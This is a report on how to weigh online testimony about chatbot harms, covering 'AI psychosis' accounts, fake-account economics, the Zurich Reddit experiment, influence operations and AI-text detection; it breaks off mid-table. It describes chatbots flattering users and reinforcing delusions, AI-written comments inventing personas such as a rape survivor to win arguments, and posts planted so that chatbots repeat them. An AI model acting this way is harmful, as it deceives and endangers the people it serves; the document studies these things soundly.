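# Weighing online testimony about chatbot harms when some of it is fake or machine-written

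## How forum posts become evidence about chatbot harms

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for work, advice and company. In 2025 some of them, and often their relatives, began to describe harms, including delusions that grew over weeks of conversation, encouragement of self-harm, and emotional attachments that displaced a marriage. People loosely use the term "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, for delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

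Much of what the public knows about chatbot harms started as testimony, meaning a person's own account of what happened to them or someone close to them, made in a post, complaint, review or survey. Online testimony is easy to invent, and chatbots have made it easier. But it is often true, and for much of 2025 hardly anyone outside the AI companies had better evidence. So a journalist, lab employee or regulator who reads it can err by believing a false report or by dismissing a true one.

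### From a Reddit thread to the attorneys general

In spring 2025, a Reddit user started a thread called "ChatGPT induced psychosis" on the r/ChatGPT board. People replied with stories of partners and relatives who had come to believe, with the chatbot's encouragement, that they had a sacred mission. Miles Klee, a reporter at Rolling Stone, interviewed several people with such stories for an article on "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies". The thread's exact date is uncertain, but the article was out by 5 May 2025, when Jones (2025) discussed it on a Whitworth University site. NDTV's *Experts Alarmed After Some ChatGPT Users Experience Bizarre Delusions* and Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* both trace Klee's story to Reddit, so the link between Reddit and the article is well supported.

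Errors appeared in retellings almost at once. Tangermann reported that ChatGPT had called the husband of a 41-year-old nonprofit worker, who was divorcing him, a "spiral starchild" and "river walker". Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, drew on the same Rolling Stone article but wrote that ChatGPT had used those titles for a teacher's long-time partner. At least one of them seems to have the wrong couple. The error has no bearing on whether the messages existed, but it occurred even though both writers were named and had a published article to work from.

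On 20 May the story appeared in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on economic policy. *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) classes the harm described in the Reddit testimony and the Rolling Stone feature as harm that "has occurred". The entry's summary and reasoning are labelled as AI-generated and not the OECD's official views. The entry gives no sign that anyone checked any of the posters, but a reader who first saw the case there could easily take it for an investigated incident.

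Clinicians began worrying about chatbots independently of Reddit. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in a 2023 editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he then began hearing from users and especially from their relatives. Attention grew in 2025. Dolan reports that monthly views of the editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. The journal received Østergaard's follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), on 24 July, and the editors accepted it two days later.

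The press also supplied the clinicians' material. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, had noticed patients whose chatbots validated their delusions, and he then reviewed existing media reports, according to a Guardian story relayed by Slashdot. His group's clinical preprint, *Delusions by design?* (Morrin and colleagues, 10 July 2025), takes its cases largely from journalism, so treating the paper and the news reports as separate evidence counts the same people twice.

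OpenAI received warnings before the thread appeared. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), found that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A mother's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission dates from the same month, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. On 25 April the company released an update that flattered users so heavily that within two days it decided to withdraw it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the failed update, and reports of troubling conversations "online and in emails" helped OpenAI piece the problem together. Forum posts fall under the last of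 these, but nobody has shown how much weight they had.

The link to regulators is the weakest. On 9 December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs, where "sycophantic" means telling users what they want to hear. The letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) cites neither the thread nor Rolling Stone. Its footnotes on deaths and delusions mostly cite the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reuters, NPR and local television, along with a court order and a medical case report. The attorneys general add that many of their offices had received similar complaints directly. The letter also refers to "incidents of poisoning", but its only source for this is a case report of one patient.

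The Reddit thread led to a magazine story and helped make the problem visible to the public. The link from that story to policy is less direct, and much of the influence came from emails, patients and later newspaper investigations.

### Why anecdotes came first

A chatbot conversation takes place between the user and the company's servers, with no one else listening. The stored chat log can show exactly what the chatbot wrote, but outsiders see it only if the user shares it, a relative finds it, or a court orders its release. Relatives mostly see how the user behaves afterwards, and a forum is an obvious place to ask whether anyone else has seen the same behaviour.

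OpenAI had the chat logs, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines to a regulator, which looks for patterns. In Britain they do this through the Yellow Card scheme. Chatbots had no equivalent. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge of the problem is divided. Clinicians see patients but not the workings of the model, developers have the conversations but lack clinical framing, and regulators can enforce rules but have "no signal to act on". In August 2026, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues were still only recommending that Britain adapt the Yellow Card scheme. The attorneys general had meanwhile asked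 companies to log incidents publicly and publish complaint statistics, which suggests that they could not get those numbers any other way.

The first company figures came on 27 October, nearly six months after the Rolling Stone article. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't count diagnoses or show whether ChatGPT contributed to the signs. It is also fragile because the conditions are rare, as OpenAI concedes in a footnote. If a detector wrongly flagged only 5 unaffected users in every 10,000, those errors would account for 5 of the 7 users per 10,000 in the estimate, unless the company corrected for them.

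### What a single post can support

Writers who cite a post about chatbot harm tend to conflate four claims: that such a harm can happen, that it deserves investigation, that it happens at a certain rate, and that the chatbot caused it. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that a harm deserves investigation, and one unverified post can be enough. Drug-safety staff use the word "signal" for a pattern in reports that is strong enough to justify looking further but doesn't establish a cause or a rate. One post is hardly a pattern, but a specific and serious one is a good reason to search for others, because searching takes little effort. A signal deserves extra weight when the people raising it have little reason to invent it. For example, the moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit board for enthusiasts of fast AI progress, said that they had banned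 "over 100" users who thought they had made an incredible discovery or created a god, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*.

One true case is enough to show that a harm can happen, but an anonymous post alone cannot establish that the case is true. The same account can if a chat log, hospital record or court file supports it. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that most of the patients he was describing had talked to him about their AI use and shown him transcripts on their phones, and in one case a printout. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, points in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) to the young man who entered Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had reinforced his belief that he was an assassin.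 Those records establish that a chatbot can encourage a delusion, however unreliable forum posts may be.

Even a hundred posts can't show how common the harm is unless we know the size of the group the posters belong to. Still, Tangermann wrote in May of "countless" users, and by June a Futurism report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, called the phenomenon "extremely widespread" based on what its reporter saw online. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists, as Au Yeung and colleagues note, and nobody has counted the heavy users who come to no apparent harm. Coverage also brings out more witnesses. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man named Brooks went to the New York Times about his own delusional episode, and that another user, James, came across the story there while still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot. Tangermann's article asked readers for their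 own stories. Such requests are a good way to find real victims, but they make reports rise after publication even if the number of victims stays flat.

Clinics offer a partial check on the forum posts, and the experience of one clinician, Torous, contradicts them. He treats psychosis and expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. He considers cases in which a chatbot sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it "very rare". But he and Sakata each see only their own clinic's patients, and Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, found no epidemiological studies that could decide between their accounts.

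Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. Torous and colleagues sort cases by the chatbot's role. It can be a catalyst that triggers symptoms in someone who had never had them, an amplifier that worsens an existing illness, a co-author that helps build a story that leads to risky acts, or the object of the delusion. A wife's post about a husband who thinks ChatGPT is a god could fit any of these roles. He may already have been developing schizophrenia, in which case taking the chatbot away might change nothing, and his wife could be honest without knowing this. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) presents a full clinical case of new-onset psychosis, partly because media anecdotes had left the question of cause open.

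Even true stories may describe coincidences. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that with some 122 million people using ChatGPT daily, some first psychotic breaks will coincide with starting to use it. If, for illustration, 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, 122 million daily users would have 24,400 episodes a year, or about 67 a day, even if the chatbot contributed nothing. We would therefore expect a long thread of sincere, accurate stories whether or not chatbots cause psychosis. The essay still treats sycophancy as a real problem, and rightly, since the chance argument is about how often psychosis starts, not what the chatbot wrote to people who were already ill.

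### Who is speaking, and who wrote the words

All of this assumes that the person in the post exists. Readers of any online account now have to ask whether the speaker is who they claim to be and, separately, whether a person or a language model wrote the text.

| | Human-written text | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| **Real speaker** | A woman types out what happened to her husband. | The same woman gives a chatbot her notes and posts the account it drafts. |
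| **False speaker** | A paid writer invents a husband and posts as his wife. | An operator has a chatbot produce fifty invented wives and posts each from a different account. |

"Machine-written" here means that a language model produced all or most of the text, whoever posted it and whether or not it is true. Readers who assume that a post is fake because it sounds like ChatGPT will wrongly dismiss the woman in the top right cell. Those who assume that human-sounding prose is genuine will wrongly trust the paid writer in the bottom left. A real speaker can also be wrong about what happened, so placing a post in the table, even confidently, doesn't settle whether its story is true.

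The same question applies to official documents. One link in the attorneys general's letter includes a tag that ChatGPT adds to the web addresses it provides. Someone drafting the letter probably found that source by asking a chatbot, but that isn't evidence against the letter.

An account is inauthentic when its operator is not the person, or the kind of person, they claim to be. Astroturfing uses paid or organised messages made to look like the independent views of ordinary people. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. The two overlap, but an influence operation can also work through a sham research institute or a front newspaper instead of imitating ordinary people.

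Contamination is the share of a pool of reports that does not come from people with the experience described. If 100 posts describe a partner's delusions and 15 of the writers have no such partner, contamination is 15%. A woman who uses a chatbot to draft a post about her own partner does not add to contamination. Bored users who invent stories do, even if they are not part of an organized effort to deceive. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) uses 2,428 posts from two Reddit boards as evidence of "lived user experience" and describes no check on who wrote them. It also puts 146 posts under alignment and existential risk, a category for fears about advanced AI. Those fears are worth studying, but most of the posts about them are not accounts of something that happened to the writer.

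Contamination pushes readers towards believing false reports, which partly harms real victims. Torous worries that people with genuine AI-induced psychosis "are getting drowned out" as the label spreads to everything involving a chatbot. Dismissing true reports is harder to notice, since nobody keeps a record of the messages they ignored. The LessWrong essay is a rare case of someone admitting to it. Its writer, who often posts about language models, receives many messages from people frightened by their conversations with ChatGPT, and had "kind of learned to tune it out".

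## Who plants false testimony, how they do it and what it costs

The share of fake reports to expect depends on who gains from inventing them and how cheaply they can do it. Phone verification for a hundred fake US accounts costs about $26, so money is hardly an obstacle. Governments, marketing firms and one team of university researchers have all run fake accounts in recent years, and some of those accounts argued about AI. But only one documented operation made up first-hand stories of harm from a chatbot, and those stories were about stolen data, not delusions or self-harm.

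### Why anyone would invent a chatbot story

The simplest motive is amusement. On 18 June 2024, in the middle of an argument on X, an account posted what looked like an error message exposing it as a Russian propaganda account. The message contained an instruction in Russian to support the Trump administration and a notice that the user's credits for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had run out. OpenAI concluded in *Hoax* (2024) that its models could not have produced the message and that someone had apparently typed it by hand. The code was invalid and got the model's name wrong. The same account, probably run from the United States, had been using ChatGPT to pick fights about motorcycles, fantasy games and whether the earth is flat. The post got five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further and brought calls from the press. OpenAI thought this was partly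 because people liked the idea of an inept Russian troll.

People who want attention or sympathy have to keep the lie going for longer, and they may prepare evidence for reporters. A fake food-delivery "whistleblower" on Reddit did this in January 2026. Someone posing as a chatbot victim could prepare a fake chat log.

Money is another motive for false testimony. Someone suing a chatbot company may embellish, and the company may suggest that the plaintiff did. Inventing a whole story is riskier in a lawsuit than on a forum, because the company holds the chat log and can produce it. An AI company would gain if a competitor's chatbot looked dangerous, but nobody has shown that one has planted such stories. Sellers of unrelated products now also have a reason to plant posts on Reddit, because chatbots draw on it for their answers.

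Campaigners on both sides of AI policy also stand to gain. Frightening stories help those who want regulation, while those who oppose it benefit from reassuring stories and from any suggestion that the frightening ones are fake. Governments may want a rival country's technology to look harmful.

Sometimes false testimony is posted with no intent to deceive. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, recalls that Meta once released AI bots into Facebook groups, where one claimed to have a child in a New York City programme for gifted pupils. Meta had labelled the posts as coming from its AI, but without the label a parent reading the group would have had no reason to doubt them.

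### What a hundred accounts cost

Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number and text a code to it. Sellers get around this with SIM farms, banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes for buyers. In December 2025, researchers at Cambridge launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to verify an account on more than 500 platforms, and published an analysis of a year's prices in the journal *Science*. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. In Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and the rules require photo ID, it cost $4.93. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X and Instagram.

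Cheap verifications often fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference comes from the kind of number supplied. Virtual numbers often carry data identifying them as a business provider's, and many platforms block them. Numbers on physical SIM cards look much like any other customer's.

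Next, the operator ages the account by posting harmless things for weeks or months, because a day-old profile with no history looks suspicious and many Reddit boards automatically hide posts from new users. Some small vendors do this by hand and sell the "farmed" accounts. One group of Chinese operators wrote down its version of this routine and asked ChatGPT to polish it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the group's plans for Facebook, which called for trustworthy personas with a daily life, a base of lifestyle and current-affairs posts, backup accounts, and spontaneous-looking exchanges between accounts.

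Some Reddit boards also require an account to have a minimum amount of karma, a running score that rises when other users vote for its posts. Language models make karma easy to earn. The accounts in the University of Zurich experiment, described below, collected more than 10,000 points in about four months. If the 13 surviving accounts earned all of them, they averaged about 770 each.

The last step is buying votes. Reddit shows a post to more people when it gets votes quickly, so a buyer needs only enough votes to reach real readers, who may then upvote it themselves. The Cambridge index gives prices for verifications but not for votes. However, the University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 fake comments or 90,000 fake views for a typical post.

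The table shows the verification cost for 100 accounts. It may overstate the cost because it assumes that sellers charge for failed attempts. The last row uses the survival rate from the Zurich experiment, where only 13 of 34 accounts lasted beyond the first two weeks.

| 100 usable accounts | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| UK numbers, every attempt works | 100 × $0.10 | $10 |
| US numbers, every attempt works | 100 × $0.26 | $26 |
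| US numbers, 90% of attempts work | 111 × $0.26 | $29 |
| US numbers, 21% of attempts work | 476 × $0.26 | $124 |
| US numbers, 21% work and 13 in 34 accounts survive | 1,248 × $0.26 | $324 |
| Japanese numbers, every attempt works | 100 × $4.93 | $493 |

Labour probably costs more than any of this. If someone spends five minutes a day on each of the 100 accounts for a month, that takes 250 hours, or $1,250 at $5 an hour. With 2,000 bought comments for about €100, the whole campaign still costs less than $2,000, even with the most wasteful US supplier in the table. Software can also cut the labour. The Chinese operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to their accounts automatically.

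None of these prices is for Reddit. Reddit has long let people sign up without a phone number, so verification there may cost nothing, and nearly all the expense would come from ageing accounts and replacing banned ones.

At these prices, almost anyone with a grudge could afford a campaign. That is a good reason to check accounts but a weak reason to assume that a given poster is fake. Scammers, political operators and people who want more followers buy from the same market, and the prices aren't evidence that anyone is buying accounts to complain about chatbots.

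### The Zurich experiment

The most detailed example of invented personal testimony on a forum comes from researchers at the University of Zurich, who planted it on r/changemyview. On this Reddit board of nearly 4 million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted comments written by language models without telling anyone and counted the deltas they received.

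They tried to launch 34 accounts. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning they could still view the board but nobody else could see their posts. The other 13 stayed active. The Decoder reports that they wrote 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. Together they wrote about 15 comments a day on a board that gets about 7,000 posts a day, or roughly 0.2% of the traffic.

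The researchers describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft summary of the results. They randomly assigned each post to one of three approaches. In the personalised one, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Models then drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the winner was harmless, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

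The models also made up personal histories. Willison quotes a planned prompt that forbade lying about facts but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists separate accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and someone who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The supposed rape victim's comment began "I'm a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape". He said he was 15 and the woman 22, admitted to mixed feelings, and said she had targeted several other kids, who had all kept quiet. Readers often take hesitation and awkward detail like this as signs that someone is telling the truth, but here a language model produced both to make a debating point.

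The accounts were persuasive, at least by the board's own measure, the delta. Personalised comments won one 18% of the time, generic comments 17%, and comments from a model trained on past winners 9%, against about 3% for human commenters. The gap may overstate the models' skill. The researchers analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they commented on, because the others had since disappeared. Willison also points out that the bots could invent relevant experiences while honest people had to rely on their own. The experiment may therefore have measured the advantage of lying as much as the models' skill, and either is a concern for anyone judging testimony.

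The researchers reported that users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. This is their own account, and it misses readers who kept their doubts private. Reddit's systems were much better at catching the accounts than readers were at spotting the false stories, since most of the accounts were gone within two weeks.

The experiment came to light only because the researchers disclosed it. In March 2025, as their study plan required, they sent the moderators an apology, a draft of the results and a list of accounts. The moderators complained to the university and told the board's members on 26 April, leaving the surviving accounts' comments up so that people could read them in context. The moderators also said that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" that the ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it first. According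 to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands, and The Washington Post then reported that the researchers had decided not to publish.

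If the team had kept quiet, readers would probably still take the survivor's story as one man's recollection. An operator with worse intentions would not disclose the deception.

### Posts written for chatbots to read

Fake posts usually aim to persuade the people who read them, but companies may also plant them to influence chatbots' answers. In late May 2026 the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit board about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about hormone replacement therapy and about peptides, short chains of amino acids that companies often sell off-label or on the grey market. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators said companies had been posting covertly so that chatbots would repeat the material, a practice marketers call "answer engine optimization". The moderators said that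 a surge of genuine interest in peptides and of AI-written posts had also strained the board, so we can't infer from the ban how many posts came from companies.

The technique may need little text. Koebler later covered a study in which 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia were enough to make an AI agent that retrieved them produce spam fairly consistently.

A post like this can work without any upvotes if a chatbot finds it, so likes and replies are a poor measure of its reach. It could also mislead anyone checking a story of chatbot harm. For example, a planted post might claim that a chatbot told a teenager to stop taking insulin. If a reporter then asks another chatbot about similar cases and it describes the planted post in new words, the reporter will seem to have two sources when both are the same post.

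### Operations that OpenAI exposed

Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on groups that used its models for influence operations. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that launched it. In Category 1 a campaign stays on one platform. In Category 2 it appears on several platforms, but few real people pick it up. Higher categories involve mainstream media coverage and then responses from public figures. The Record noted that none of the operations in the first report scored above 2.

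A commercial campaign in the Philippines shows why the low scores persisted. According to OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025), Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company, used ChatGPT to analyse posts about Philippine politics, choose themes, and write comments of up to about ten words that mostly praised President Marcos or mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte. The company posted the same videos with different captions on five TikTok channels, and dozens of other accounts added the comments. It also commented on news stories on Facebook. The campaign produced thousands of comments, but most of those OpenAI found got no response, and none got more than single-digit likes, shares or replies. The company also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the campaign, probably to show its current client and future ones.

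The two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 reached many more people, mostly through institutions. In the Russian one, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark", the operators apparently used an invented person to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America. Its local staff seem to have done honest research without knowing who was behind it. The operators also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

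The operation's biggest success was a school hoax. The operators claimed in internal reports to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish report about it led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, and they sometimes took credit for things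 they hadn't done, so these reports are poor evidence of the operation's reach unless someone checks them, as OpenAI tried to.

The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors, mainly about the US-Iran conflict. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. According to NPR, NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists in Middle East Monitor. The same operators also wrote batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

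| Operation | Size | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fake "Russian troll" error message, 2024 | One X account | Thousands of retweets, press inquiries; upper Category 3 |
| "High Five", Philippines, 2025 | Thousands of comments, five TikTok channels | Single-digit responses at most; Category 2 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", China, and linked accounts, from late 2025 | A network of X accounts | Little or no engagement; Category 1 |
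| Iranian fake journalists, 2025–2026 | Seven personas, nearly 100 articles | About a dozen outlets, some with large audiences |
| "Dark Clark", Russia, disclosed in 2026 | A fake research centre with real staff | Official denials, a politician's response; Category 5 |

In these cases, a campaign's size had little to do with how far it spread. One prankster outdid thousands of paid comments, and the campaigns that spread furthest got an editor, a school or a politician to pass the story on. The obvious target for someone inventing a chatbot harm would be a reporter collecting cases, or an official who quotes that reporter, more than the forum.

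OpenAI mainly sees operations that use its own products, and it scores them itself. It could miss a campaign run entirely on a downloadable Chinese model.

### Paid campaigns about AI

The best-documented spending to influence arguments about AI goes to real people with large followings. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a new $100 million network of political funds to support politicians friendly to the AI industry. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (Lorenz, 2026), a WIRED story, describes a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers who posed before an American flag and praised American-made AI. She labelled the post an advertisement but didn't say that the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, had paid for it. The campaign's reported rate was $5,000 for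 a TikTok video, enough to buy about 19,000 US phone verifications.

In November 2026, Model Republic, an outlet linked to the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, reported on a larger network in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026). It found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles in at least two dozen campaigns about AI, mostly without saying so. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that their shortened links all passed through the same tracking address, which recorded the influencer and the campaign. Many of the links then led to pages whose addresses named the marketing firm Urban Legend as the source of the click. The firm pays per click or other action, according to earlier WIRED reporting, and declined to comment to Model Republic.

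The promoted articles mostly defended chip sales to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Others attacked "AI doomers" or regulation, and only three urged caution about AI. The attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence that one AI company was paying to damage another, because Urban Legend's campaigns sometimes conflict. One post in the same network was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, which has ties to OpenAI's president. None of the campaigns described above consisted of stories about what a chatbot did to someone.

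Checks for fake accounts would miss all of this, because the speakers are who they claim to be and only the payment is hidden. Model Republic caught it through the links.

Most of this reporting comes from groups and journalists who are suspicious of the industry and naturally look for industry money. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, publicised Lorenz's findings under the heading *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). If a pro-regulation group paid people to tell frightening stories, fewer investigators might be looking for it.

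### The one documented case of invented chatbot harm

The clearest case of fabricated testimony about chatbot harm comes from the Chinese operations that OpenAI described in June 2026. Starting in late 2025, a set of X accounts posted versions of the same complaint, that someone had compromised the user's ChatGPT data and that the user's life had suffered as a result. OpenAI called the allegations "entirely false".

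The accounts complaining about ChatGPT didn't use text from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI tied them to a second group that posted ChatGPT's output criticising US tariffs and technology policy. The complaining accounts repeatedly reposted and replied to that group. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. Every account quoting that post dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a handful of times. X appears to have suspended them all independently. One operator in the tariff group, whose prompts resembled the language of China's public security system, described its accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments.

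OpenAI is both the target of these complaints and the accuser, and it calls the link between the two groups only "likely". X's suspensions are the best independent support, though they are better evidence that the accounts were fake than that China ran them. The campaign also failed, as most of the posts got little or no response and OpenAI found no sign that any large genuine account had repeated the claims.

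A second Chinese campaign, "Data Center Bandwagon", tried to exploit a grievance about AI that real people already had, rather than inventing a chatbot victim. Its operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. An operation interested in AI psychosis could likewise spread true stories, which would be less work than writing false ones. So when fake accounts repeat a woman's story about her husband, it shows that somebody finds the story useful, but she may still be telling the truth.

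No documented operation has fabricated stories of delusions, self-harm or emotional dependence on a chatbot. This is some evidence against a large, clumsy campaign of invented psychosis stories, which would have had a fair chance of being caught by now. OpenAI investigates influence operations, publishes the results, and would have good reason to announce that its critics were fake. It has already investigated accounts complaining about ChatGPT and gone public when it found false ones. The one known campaign did not start the story, because the accounts that OpenAI dated were created months after the Reddit thread of spring 2025.

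The absence can't rule out smaller or more careful fabrication. Investigators detect coordination, and a bored teenager who invents a boyfriend with a messiah complex is acting alone. The accounts that OpenAI found were new and had almost no friends. The Zurich accounts had months of history and thousands of karma points, and they kept posting invented stories on a well-moderated board until the people running them disclosed the deception.

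## Testing whether a post was written by a machine

The people who argued with the Zurich accounts apparently never suspected that a language model was writing to them, though a detector or a practised reader might have caught it. The best detectors and readers now identify most text that a chatbot wrote from scratch, and in tests they rarely mistake human writing for a chatbot's. But the human writing in those tests is mostly essays, articles and reviews from before ChatGPT existed. Testimony about chatbots is often shorter, and it can come from people who have spent months talking to one.

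A test's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both, so judging a test requires both numbers.

### Measuring how predictable the words are

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. People pick unlikely words more often than models do. Several free detectors use this difference by running the text through a small language model and checking how well it predicts each word.

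Fast-DetectGPT is a widely used example. At each word, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the writer's choice and subtracts the average it would expect if the model had chosen the word itself. It adds up these differences and divides by their expected spread:

$$d = \frac{\sum_t \left(\log p(x_t) - \mu_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the word the writer used, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the log-probability over all the words the model might have put there. Suppose a post begins "My husband was so" and the model gives "tired" a probability of 60%, "angry" 30% and "luminous" 10%. The mean log-probability is −0.90. The log-probability of "tired" is −0.51, above the mean, and that of "luminous" is −2.30, well below it. A text full of choices like "tired" gets a high score and looks machine-written.

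The formula also shows why short posts are hard to judge. If every word exceeds the average by the same small amount, the top of the fraction grows with the number of words, but the bottom grows only with the square root of that number. A 400-word post therefore scores four times as high as a 25-word comment in the same style.

In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had four language models write Reddit posts and comments to match real ones from before ChatGPT. They then measured how often Fast-DetectGPT scored a random machine text higher than a random human one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 88% to 97% for posts, depending on the model, but for comments it was 79% with GPT-4o and only 55% with the model that was hardest to detect. They also excluded texts under 200 characters as too short to score, which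 ruled out more than half of the comments on the advice boards they studied. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) set a higher minimum of 250 tokens (words or parts of words), which removed about three-quarters of their Reddit comments.

Paraphrasing also makes these detectors less reliable. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports that Fast-DetectGPT caught every machine-written article in a set of 60, half of them by GPT-4o. In another set, where a model had reworded GPT-4o's articles, it caught 57% of the machine-written ones.

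### Detectors that learn from examples

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products, and outsiders know only roughly how they work. Pangram is a neural network trained on human texts paired with closely matching machine-written ones. Its makers repeatedly look for human texts that it misclassifies and retrain it on those, which lowers the false-positive rate. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero as a neural classifier too, whereas the research group Epoch AI says that it relies on how surprising the words are and how much that varies across the text.

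Several outside groups have tested these products. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including blogs and customer reviews, and matching texts from four language models. Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words by published authors and had three models write on similar topics. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Pangram, ran the largest test, in *Frontier models need only one text*.

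| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
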